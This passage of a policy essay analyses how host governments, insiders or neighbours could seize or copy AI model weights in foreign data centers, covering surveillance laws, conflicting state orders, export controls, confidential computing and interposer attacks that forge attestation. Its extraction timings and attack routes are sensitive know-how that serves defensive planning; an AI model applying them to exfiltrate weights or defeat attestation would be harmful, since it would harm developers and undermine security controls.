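In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include more companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The new definition can cover a data center operator that never deals with the people whose messages pass through its machines, so a directive could go to the company running the building without the developer's involvement. Critics argued that the change could dramatically expand surveillance, CyberScoop reports. Its effect on weights is smaller, because it changes who must help the government and not what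 the government may collect.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but the court had approved another year of collection in March, and the directives remain binding until they expire. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives March 17, 2027 as the last day of collection under the existing orders. The House voted in April to extend the law to 2029, but the Senate refused to take up the bill. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Without a renewal, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

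Despite the lapse, prosecutors can use search warrants and subpoenas to obtain weights stored in the United States, because both can cover a company's own files.

### Four countries compared

The table takes one leading law from each country.

| | China: National Intelligence Law | India: IT Act, section 69 | United Kingdom: equipment interference | United States: section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
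| Who orders it | Civilian, police or military intelligence agencies | Top official of the national or a state home ministry | Secretary of State, for the intelligence services | Attorney General or Director of National Intelligence |
| Judge's approval | Not mentioned | Not required | Yes, by a Judicial Commissioner | For the yearly program, not for each target |
| Scope | "Necessary support, assistance and cooperation" | "Any information" on a computer | "Any other information" on equipment | "Target communications" |
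| Weights covered? | Yes, in effect | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Secret? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of refusal | Up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | Injunction, for telecoms operators | Contempt of court |
| Way to object | Complaint to the authorities | No appeal in the rules; a committee reviews orders | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Challenge before the surveillance court |
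| Status | In force, amended in 2018 | In force | In force | Lapsed; existing directives run to March 2027 |

The results don't follow the usual division between friendly and hostile states. India is a democracy where American AI companies are keen to do business, yet its law is broad, carries long prison terms and doesn't require a judge's approval. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its law is also worded broadly enough to cover weights. The main difference is that in Britain a judge reviews the hacking before it starts.

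The row on refusal does not rank the countries by danger either. Refusal can bring fifteen days' detention in China and seven years in India, but China's law also allows prosecution, and an agency that can requisition the building has less need to threaten anyone.

### How far courts restrain the state in practice

Officials may not use every power the law gives them, and written safeguards may not work in practice. Secrecy makes both hard to check.

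The American surveillance court's oversight can be hard to follow from outside. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records that the law required, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. It demanded changes but still authorized another year of collection. The government had until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary of it, and had not done so by late October, when two senators complained. Most people learned of the problem from leaks and senators' letters. The dispute also concerned Americans' privacy, and a foreign developer with weights in Virginia could not count on the court to take the same interest in its property.

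Companies can challenge a directive in the same court, but they may lose. In 2008 a provider resisted a directive that the government had issued under an earlier law, since expired. The court held that the directive remained binding, and the review court upheld the decision. The government still seems to take the prospect of resistance seriously. The Director of National Intelligence told Congress in November 2026 that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that Congress should renew the law soon so that companies would not refuse to cooperate.

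India's main safeguard, its Review Committee, can act too late to protect weights. The committee has to meet only once every two months, and an order first runs for up to 60 days, so an agency could use an order for its full term before the committee reviewed it. A petition archived in CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, challenges the 2009 rules and may still change the system, but a ruling against the rules would not recover weights that had already been copied.

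Britain's check is better timed, because a commissioner can refuse a warrant before any copying begins. Outsiders can't see how a commissioner would weigh a request for a foreign company's model, and the decision might depend on how far the government treats having its own advanced AI as a matter of national security. In China the safeguards depend on the authorities policing themselves. Officers can be punished under the law for leaking trade secrets, but an officer who copies weights on his superiors' orders is unlikely to be punished, because those superiors enforce the rule.

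International law offers the home state little help. According to Kurosaki, states disagree on whether a state breaks international law when it secretly enters computers in another country and copies data. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access violates the sovereignty of the country where the computers are. Most Western states see a violation only if there is some damage or loss of function, and copying weights leaves the model working normally.

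Even on the strictest of these views, sovereignty protects the country where the machines are, not the country where the model was made. A third state that hacked an American model in Mumbai would violate India's sovereignty, but India would not violate American sovereignty by taking the model itself, under its own law and on its own soil. The American government could protest or threaten sanctions, but it would probably have a clear legal claim only if India had already promised not to take the model, for example in a treaty or an agreement about the data center.

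## What happens when two states give opposite orders?

Suppose India's Home Ministry orders an American developer's subsidiary in Mumbai to hand over the weights on its machines, while the US Commerce Department forbids the developer to release them. Each order can be valid under the law of the state that gave it. No court has automatic authority over both governments, so the outcome depends on whom each government can punish and what it can physically take.

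### Territory and nationality

A state usually claims authority over a data center on one of two grounds. The territorial principle covers conduct on the state's soil and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers the state's citizens and companies wherever they act. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) takes both principles from a standard restatement of American foreign relations law. India can regulate a data center in Mumbai because it is in India, and the United States can regulate the same data center if an American company such as Amazon runs it. If a French company rents the machines to serve its model, France can claim authority over that company too.

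A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control also depends on the state's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. A court can address an order to anyone in the world, but police can normally search buildings and arrest people only in their own country. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands, gives the hypothetical example of Canadian officers arriving in Paris with an Ontario warrant. French police would probably arrest them for trespassing.

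A state that wants something abroad therefore looks for a subsidiary, an employee or a bank account within its own borders and applies pressure there. In the Mumbai example, the machines and the local staff are in India, while the headquarters, the executives and probably most of the money are in the United States.

### American operators abroad

To estimate how often a data center falls under a foreign state's authority, Richardson and colleagues listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries other than the United States. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where it gave no clear results. They checked every entry manually. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

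Projects operated by US companies made up 18 percent of the total by number but accounted for 48 percent of the $360 billion in recorded investment. On average, each had about four times as much investment as other projects. The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because few projects publish their number of chips. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by investment. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects, which accounted for 5 percent of investment, though the researchers think their data understates China's role.

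The biggest gap is that the researchers found no operator for 53 percent of the projects, which hold 36 percent of the value. American companies' share of the value would stay at 48 percent if they ran none of these projects and rise to 84 percent if they ran all of them. The search question may also have favored projects that governments describe as sovereign over ordinary commercial sites. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the UAE announced its five-gigawatt complex.

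Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They start with an outside estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States, then add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. The 48 percent is a share of announced money rather than capacity, so the total is only a rough guide. But the American share is large enough that many countries that host data centers still have to take a second government into account.

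An American developer has an advantage if the operator abroad is also American, because the US government can order both companies to refuse a host state's demand. If a local company runs the machines, the US government has much less control over the people closest to the weights.

### Apple's customers in China

The Stored Communications Act bars US companies from disclosing the content of communications to foreign authorities unless the order comes through the American courts (Geist 2026, *Scoping in the Tech Giants*). As long as Apple held Chinese customers' messages and photos, it could not lawfully give them to Chinese police on a Chinese order alone.

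In 2018 Apple transferred the operation of iCloud, its online storage service, in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. The data and its decryption keys moved to China. Apple said that it alone would control the keys, but the Chinese company was now the legal custodian of the data, so Chinese authorities could send their demands to it. The Stored Communications Act restricts American providers, and under this arrangement Apple would not be the one disclosing the data. This largely resolved the conflict between the two states' laws in China's favor.

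A developer could try the same arrangement with weights by licensing a model to a local company and letting that company answer the host state's orders, but it would work less well because export controls regulate who receives the item. Giving the weights to the local company may itself need a license, whereas changing custodians can avoid the Stored Communications Act, which regulates disclosure by the custodian. The Act also would not help the developer refuse an order, because the weights are the developer's own property and not a customer's communications.

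The 2018 CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act to require American providers to produce data under their control even if they store it abroad. It also lets the United States make agreements, as it has with Britain and Australia, that allow a partner's authorities to send orders directly to American companies. Richardson and colleagues point out that Chinese laws also reach Chinese companies' data wherever they store it.

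If a French developer rents Amazon's machines in Frankfurt, an American court might use the CLOUD Act to order Amazon to produce the developer's checkpoint, because it is a customer's file held by an American company. As in the Mumbai example, a key kept at the developer's headquarters would protect the stored file but not the weights on the running machines.

### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order to build or keep the means to carry out later warrants. The notice demanded a way to disclose data in iCloud backups, including by removing encryption where practicable. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, it applied to iCloud users everywhere. That description comes from a ruling of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal,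 which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal worked from "assumed facts" so that it could hear the case in public without confirming the notice.

Apple could not fully comply with the notice while it offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts backups so that even Apple can't read them. It withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 and challenged the notice the next month. The government asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal to keep even the bare details of the case secret, but the judges refused.

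The United States objected to a British order that covered American citizens. City AM's *UK orders Apple to give access to encrypted iCloud backups* reported that, after pressure from Vice President JD Vance and intelligence chief Tulsi Gabbard, the Home Office issued a second notice in September that covered only British users. The pressure worked before any court had ruled on the order's merits, which is encouraging for a developer whose home state has influence over the host. However, Washington stopped pushing once the order no longer covered its own citizens.

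The case is still open, and a final hearing should follow in 2027. Apple filed a second complaint, which the tribunal disclosed to the campaign group Liberty in August 2026 (Liberty, 2026). On November 19 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice, and rejected the government's claim that admitting this would harm national security. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* reports that the tribunal also issued sealed rulings. The government does not have to withdraw its demand, and British customers still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

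Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists five arguments Apple is making, two of which are relevant to model weights. Apple claims that Britain cannot legally order interception outside the country, and that the Investigatory Powers Act does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers. If Apple loses the second argument, Britain might be able to require a developer with a region in London to keep a decryption key where a later warrant could reach it. It is uncertain whether a notice under the Act can cover a company's own weights, because the power to issue notices exists to support warrants for communications and other data.

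Apple says it has never built a back door. It could hold to that because Britain needed Apple's engineers to build one and had no readable copy of the backups that it could take without Apple's help. A host state with a model running on its territory may not need the developer's engineers to obtain the weights.

### Canada's order to OVHcloud

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, faces a more direct conflict between two states' laws. On April 19, 2024, an Ontario court ordered the company and its Canadian subsidiary to give the federal police account data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police wanted subscriber details and metadata but not the content of any messages.

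France has a blocking statute, a law that forbids its companies to give certain information to foreign authorities outside official channels. heise online's *Canadian Court* reports a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a fine of 90,000 euros per violation. The French economy ministry warned twice that direct disclosure would be illegal. But the justice ministry promised to process a request quickly if Canada used the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one state ask the other to collect evidence. OVHcloud preserved the data and waited.

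In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. According to *What digital sovereignty?*, she found that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, partly because OVHcloud runs data centers there and presents itself on its website as a single global business. She accepted that the blocking statute applied, but gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it. She also held that the police did not have to use the treaty.

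According to the blog post, the judge in the OVHcloud case was wrong on nearly every point. The leading precedent on virtual presence involved Craigslist, an American website that had already agreed to obey a Canadian order, whereas OVHcloud refused. The post's other objections are that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent and that a law still binds a company even if prosecutors rarely use it. Geist, too, writes that a Canadian production order has no force abroad, a view that is hard to reconcile with the ruling. He describes a bill that would let judges authorize police to request some data from foreign companies, but the companies could refuse.

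OVHcloud applied for review of the decision at the end of October 2025. The French deputy Bastien Lachaud called the company's position untenable in a written question to his government, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. By July 31, 2026, Canadian authorities had charged the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply and obstructing justice, according to OVHcloud (2026). Both companies say they will contest the charges.

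More than two years after the order, Canada could prosecute OVHcloud but could not seize the data directly. If the records had been on OVHcloud's servers in Canada, the police could have asked for a search warrant and taken them. The French statute would have made little difference once officers had physical access to the servers.

The case also affects how a developer should organize a local subsidiary. The Canadian subsidiary said that the records belonged to its parent and that it had no access to them. The judge still found that it had enough control over them, partly because it had previously helped police obtain data about an address in Germany. A developer may keep its keys at headquarters so that its Mumbai staff can truthfully say they have none. If those staff have obtained data from headquarters for the police before, a court might still find that the subsidiary has enough control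 over the keys.

There is less room for compromise over weights. France was willing to give Canada the data and objected only to how Canada asked for it. An American government that considers a model too dangerous to export would refuse a request for the weights through any channel.

### Export controls on weights

US export controls can restrict the transfer of weights within a country as well as across borders. An American developer that sends a checkpoint to Mumbai exports it, and sending it on from Mumbai to Singapore is a re-export. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States is a "deemed export." Giving the checkpoint to a new user within India can count as an in-country transfer, so permission to open a region does not necessarily include permission to give the weights to the host government.

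The Commerce Department can apply these controls by publishing rules or by privately writing to one company to say it needs a license. The first export control on weights, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, is still formally in the regulations, according to the National Law Review, because Commerce stopped enforcing it that May but did not repeal it. Commerce has also restricted weights through a January 2026 rule on exports of advanced chips to China, which required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

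On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners in the United States. The models had come out days earlier. The letter was never published, so Commerce's exact reasoning is uncertain. The law firm Baker McKenzie, whose author had not seen the letter, wrote that Commerce had received a report of a way to bypass the models' safeguards that could help someone find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

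Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. A second letter on June 26 exempted some "trusted partners", and Fable returned on July 1 with extra safeguards. In late July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

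This is strong evidence that a home state can cut off foreign access to a model. One letter to a company in the United States was enough, and customers had no practical way to resist. But the order concerned access to the models and would not have stopped a foreign government from running weights it had already copied.

The episode may also have made such copying more tempting. President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that month about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch." Woodward and Rogoyski advise states without their own frontier developers to negotiate guarantees of access and to gain more control over inference. A government that follows this advice has a legitimate reason to ask for the model to run on local machines, which it could then seize if Washington sent another letter.

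### An order to surrender the weights

The order in Mumbai would conflict with US export controls if the US Commerce Department had told the developer that any release of the weights to the Indian government needs a license, which it will not grant. The Indian order relies on Section 69 of the Information Technology Act. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

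| Who | Risk if they refuse the Indian order | Risk if they release the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Mumbai with the key | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | American charges, a danger mainly if the engineer travels |
| Indian subsidiary | A fine and the loss of its business in India | American fines and loss of access to American technology |
| Executives in California | Indian charges, a danger mainly if they visit India | Up to 20 years in prison, if they willfully approved the release |
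| American parent | Loss of the Indian market and of property there | A criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, civil penalties and loss of export rights |
| Indian operator of the machines | Up to seven years in prison for the person in charge, and a fine | Possible loss of access to American chips |

The penalties give people different incentives depending on where they live. Executives in California will probably refuse the Indian order, because American prosecutors can reach them and Indian police can't. The engineer in India has more reason to comply. Arrest by local police is a more immediate threat than a 20-year maximum sentence in another country, and India is very unlikely to extradite someone for obeying an Indian order. If the engineer can release the key without anyone else's approval, the company's official position may not matter.

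A developer that keeps the key in California, out of the engineer's reach, removes that choice. India could still pressure the parent by threatening the subsidiary, and the parent could give up its Indian business rather than comply.

Export law can deter the developer and its employees from giving up the weights, but it has little effect on a government willing to take them itself. Indian officials could go to the operator and take the weights from the running machines, if they have the skill. Nobody at the developer would have approved a release, and the American government might find no one to prosecute, since India's officials act for a sovereign state on its own soil.

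When two states give opposite orders, possession of a readable copy of the weights matters more than the legal merits. A court can order OVHcloud to produce records or forbid it to do so, and the records stay in place while the case is argued. But once officials have copied the weights, a later judgment for the developer cannot restore its exclusive control.

The legal dispute matters more between friendly states. India might hold back because it wants American chips and future models, just as Britain narrowed its demand on Apple. But a government that badly wanted the model for its army might decide that having it was worth the likely loss of those chips and future models.

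### Treaty immunity

The two states' orders would be less likely to conflict if the host state agreed in advance that its officials could not enter the data center. Estonia has such an agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps backup copies of important state registers in a "data embassy" under a treaty signed in 2017. Luxembourg treats Estonia's part of the data center much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not search it or seize equipment without Estonia's consent.

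The arrangement suits backups better than it would suit a model. Luxembourg has little use for Estonia's land register, whereas almost any government could use a leading AI model. Backups can also stay encrypted until Estonia needs them, but a model has to be readable on the machines while it answers requests. Finally, Estonia is a state protecting its own records, and diplomatic immunity belongs to states. An AI company would need its home government to negotiate on its behalf, and perhaps to take formal responsibility for the premises.

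Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the idea to commercial hosting in its draft Global AI Hub Law, which its communications regulator published for comment in April 2025. The draft would let a foreign government have a data center in the kingdom that operates under that government's law, with immunities set by treaty. It would also let a company host data for foreign customers under the law of a chosen foreign state, with Saudi courts helping to enforce that state's orders. An American developer might then serve a model from Riyadh under American law.

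A treaty would protect weights better than commercial hosting, which would depend mainly on a Saudi statute that the kingdom could amend or suspend. A treaty would be harder to change, and if a host state broke it by taking an American model, the United States would have a clear legal claim that it would probably lack otherwise. A treaty could also keep out police, regulators and bankruptcy administrators, who are more likely than spies to respect it, so it would substantially help a developer worried about routine legal orders.

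Immunity offers much less protection against a government determined to have the weights. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran's leaders endorsed the seizure. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that Iran had to return the building and its documents. The captors instead published many of the documents, including some they had pieced together from shredded paper.

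A treaty for an AI region would therefore need to cover the hours before officials enter, as well as compensation afterwards. It could require the host state to give notice and let the developer erase the machines first. Even that would help only if the host state complied until the erasure was finished.

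## What can someone who holds the machines do?

An official, thief or bribed technician who reaches the machines still has to turn that access into a usable copy of the weights. Their chances depend on their skill, how long they have, whether the machines are on, and whether the developer uses confidential computing to shield the weights. A contractor acting alone has a few tools and a few minutes, whereas an intelligence service can use a laboratory.

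### Minutes, months or no time limit

A repair contractor whose escort leaves him alone for twenty minutes will find only encrypted disks and blank memory if the servers are off. The worst he can do then is leave behind a device that starts working when the servers are turned on. If the servers are running without confidential computing, the weights are readable but hard to collect in that time. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so one accelerator holds about 8 percent of the model.

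The link that carries the weights from a server's main memory to its accelerators is an easier target. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, in which a passive listener on this link used only the captured traffic to rebuild a neural network without loss. But the weights cross the link at startup, so a contractor who arrives when the model is already answering questions has missed the transfer.

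Someone with repeated access can wait for the next startup. Servers restart for updates and repairs, and a technician can cause a restart that looks like an ordinary power supply failure. The developer can respond by withholding the decryption key after any restart it can't explain. This is practical in a region with forty servers but a nuisance in one with forty thousand, where some machine probably fails every day.

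Another company with racks in the same building can get inside but has no legitimate reason to open the developer's servers. It may still be able to reach the weights from its own machines. Jain and colleagues describe an attack called TunnelS, in which a host outside the serving system copied accelerator memory at high speed while the link was idle, without interrupting the model's work. The attacker needs driver-level access to hardware that can reach the accelerators, so the danger is much greater for companies that share equipment or a poorly segmented network than for those that share only a building.

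Officials who have seized the machines have no deadline. They can call in specialists, practice on identical machines, and continue even if they ruin a few servers. Their one serious mistake would be to unplug everything and carry it off as evidence, which would erase the memory. An agency that wants the model will keep the power and cooling on. It also won't need the developer's help to interpret what it finds. According to Jain and colleagues, ordinary serving software lays the weights out in such large, regular blocks that someone can work out the model's structure from the raw bytes alone.

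### Getting a terabyte out of the building

A developer can make weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves the data center. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Over a link held to one megabit per second, the copy takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

Storing each parameter in two bytes would double the time. A thief who accepted some loss of quality could halve the original time by rounding each parameter to half a byte.

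A small region could work with an outbound link limited to one megabit per second, because text takes up little data. At roughly four bytes per token, the link could carry about 31,000 tokens a second, enough to send 70 tokens a second to some 450 users at once. A remote hacker would then need three months of undetected copying to steal the weights. A region with a thousand times as many users would need a link a thousand times faster, which would cut the time for the same theft to a little over two hours.

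None of this restricts someone inside the building, who could fill a one-terabyte removable drive in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. Carrying the drive out avoids the main network, the management network and covert channels, which IAPS lists as ways for stolen weights to leave. Guards at the door can search contractors for drives but are unlikely to search police.

### How confidential computing works

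Since a limit on traffic can't stop people on site, the developer has to prevent them from reading the weights. Confidential computing creates a protected area inside the machine, called a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes three guarantees. Confidentiality means the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the operator's software never has. Integrity means outsiders can't tamper with that memory. The third is attestation, which the developer can require before releasing the decryption key.

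Several products provide these guarantees on a server's main processor. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, extends this protection to its own chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of this technology in inference: protecting customers' data and protecting the model. A host state with access to the machines threatens both the data and the model.

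NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how a server obtains the key to the weights:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each accelerator, where no software can read it.
2. When the server starts, the accelerator and the main processor produce signed evidence of their hardware and software.
3. An attestation service compares this evidence with reference values for versions known to be good.
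4. If everything matches, the developer's key system sends the decryption key to the protected virtual machine.

The machine can then decrypt the checkpoint and load the weights over an encrypted link. NVIDIA describes the check as typically a one-time event at startup, so a passed check gives the developer no information about who has physical access to the server later. It identifies chips and software, but not the building they are in or the people guarding it.

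Many developers may not use the technology. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that it slows responses by 10 to 20 percent, and conclude that most inference runs without it. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell chips reach up to 98 percent of normal performance with the technology on. This is a seller's best case, but if it holds for ordinary workloads, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off.

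For large models, it matters how many accelerators can be protected together. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the direct links between NVIDIA's older H100 accelerators are unprotected, so traffic between them must go through the host. On Blackwell, NVIDIA encrypts these links for groups of up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its newer Vera Rubin system protects a rack of 72 accelerators. Jain and colleagues warn that one unprotected machine breaks the chain of protection, so a model that extends beyond the protected group is exposed where it crosses the boundary.

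Researchers disagree about whether the newest accelerators also encrypt their own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100, a Blackwell chip, does, but this was untested because no cloud company then offered the chip in confidential mode. Jain and colleagues count Blackwell among the chips that leave the weights in plaintext. A developer worried about a state laboratory can't rely on the more optimistic account, because *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, reports that the system does not cover attacks that open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

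### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing, all of which used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. According to KU Leuven, the Belgian university that developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, the device cost less than 50 euros and gave access to protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. The WireTap device only read the data passing through it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue built it from second-hand electronics for under $1,000 and used it to extract the key that Intel's SGX uses to sign attestations.

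Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Most of the American team behind WireTap then extended it to DDR4's successor, DDR5, in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They exploited a weakness in Intel's memory encryption. The same data always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognize repeated values without breaking the encryption. Intel had accepted this weakness so that SGX could protect one terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

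The team extracted an Intel-certified key from a fully updated machine and could then sign false attestations for any computer. It also ran AI software without any protection and still passed the check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) described a more practical device, a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The new board silently discards new data on its way to memory, so the machine keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. The researchers used it to forge attestations on Intel TDX.

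| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Guarantee that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 | Confidentiality and integrity |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Confidentiality, then attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Confidentiality; attestation on Intel |
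| DDRop (2026) | Low; no figure given | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Integrity; attestation on Intel TDX |

None of these teams stole a commercial model's weights. Forged attestation is still the most worrying result for a developer, because it defeats the check that guards the decryption key. The developer's key system would receive a valid signature and send the key to an unprotected machine. Anyone who had copied the encrypted checkpoint from a disk could then decrypt it without attacking the accelerators.

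TEE.fail needs control of the server's operating system as well as the interposer, but an operator's administrators often have that control already. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes an estimate that the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says about 15 minutes. Either would fit into a repair visit. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM, and says the attack leaves no trace.

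The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and declined to list them in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It also pointed to an integrity mode on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

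Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these systems should address. His complaint is fair, because cloud companies market them as protection against the cloud company itself. But a developer has to plan around what the hardware does. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers check a machine's location or release secrets only to listed processors in secure buildings. These measures would stop someone who forges an attestation on a home computer, but they are much weaker against a host state, whose police can enter the building where the listed processors are kept.

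### Attacks on accelerators

All four interposer attacks targeted the main processor's memory. There is less evidence on accelerators, partly because their proprietary designs, as IAPS says, make independent research difficult. IAPS believes that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys.

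Two results from 2026 concern Ampere, an older generation of NVIDIA chips. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that three teams corrupted the memory of Ampere cards, and that one team used this to read and change all of the host processor's memory. The attacks run as software on the victim's machine, so a developer can avoid them by not sharing its servers with other customers.

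The other result required physical access. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher known as Kate disturbed a chip's power supply during startup and changed fuses that NVIDIA designed to be permanent. The chip has the same design as the one in the A100, a data center accelerator. NVIDIA's attestation also depends on fuses, which hold the signing key, but changing a fuse is different from reading a secret key from one. NVIDIA first offered confidential computing with the later H100 generation, so this attack did not break it. Kate said that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, designed the circuit board for her. If so, AI may also be reducing the skill such attacks require.

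The table gives estimates of what each level of access puts at risk. These estimates are judgments, because the researchers tested individual machines, not a working inference region.

| Access | Machines off | Running | Running with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short unsupervised visit | Encrypted disks; a hidden device could cause harm later | Part of the weights, or all of them if a server happens to restart | Little that day; a hidden device could attack attestation later |
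| Repeated access as a technician | The same, with time to return for the results | All of the weights, probably | The decryption key, through forged attestation |
| Repeated access as a neighbor | Very little | The weights, if the networks or accelerators are connected | Little, unless the neighbor can open the servers |
| Open-ended possession | Encrypted disks, as long as the key stays abroad | All of the weights | Probably all of the weights, for a state with a good laboratory |

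Confidential computing is most valuable against people with little time or skill. A theft that an operator's administrator could otherwise carry out alone now requires someone to obtain special equipment and open a server, which a state that holds the building can do.

### Keys at home, remote erasure and sealed boxes

Keeping the decryption key in the home state does not protect weights that a running machine has already loaded, so the developer needs a way to erase them. It could send an erase command over the network, but the host state can cut the connection before its officials enter the data hall. That would block both the command and the alarm meant to trigger it.

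A developer can guard against this by having each machine erase the weights unless it receives a signed message from the developer at regular intervals, say every ten minutes. Cutting the network would then trigger the erasure. Officials could not fill the one-terabyte drive described above in ten minutes, but they could copy faster with several drives. They could also copy the weights before cutting the network, or leave it connected.

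The timer is also weak because it runs on hardware the officials hold. De Meulemeester and colleagues made protected machines keep using old data, and a timer is only useful if the machine can verify that the last message it received is the latest one. The developer would have to protect the timer as carefully as the weights.

False alarms would do no lasting damage, because the developer still has the original weights and can reload them once the connection returns. But every network failure longer than ten minutes would stop the service. Hospitals would object to that, and a government already worried that Washington could switch off its AI would see the timer as another way to do it.

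A tamper-responding enclosure is a sealed box with sensors that erases the secrets inside when someone tries to open it, and it works without any network. Banks use small ones to hold payment keys. An AI server is much harder to enclose because it is large, needs a lot of power and cooling, and breaks down often enough that technicians have to open it. A developer could seal only the part that holds the key, but the weights would remain outside the box while the model ran.

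*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked what the field most needs. Using confidential computing to protect AI systems came fourth in importance, and building a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) and disclose that some recommendations could bring it business. Most of that business would come from audits and security testing, so the conflict is less troubling for the ranking of hardware. The ranking treats the hardware module as something the field still has to design and build, so a developer opening a region now can't count on having one.

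Against ordinary police, these defenses could work well together. An officer with a warrant is likely to trigger the enclosure or the timer and has little reason to attack either. An intelligence agency is more likely to work quietly through the operator, keeping the network up and the service running. The timer would then never expire, so the enclosure would be the only remaining defense that doesn't depend on the developer noticing something.

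### RAND's design for secure inference

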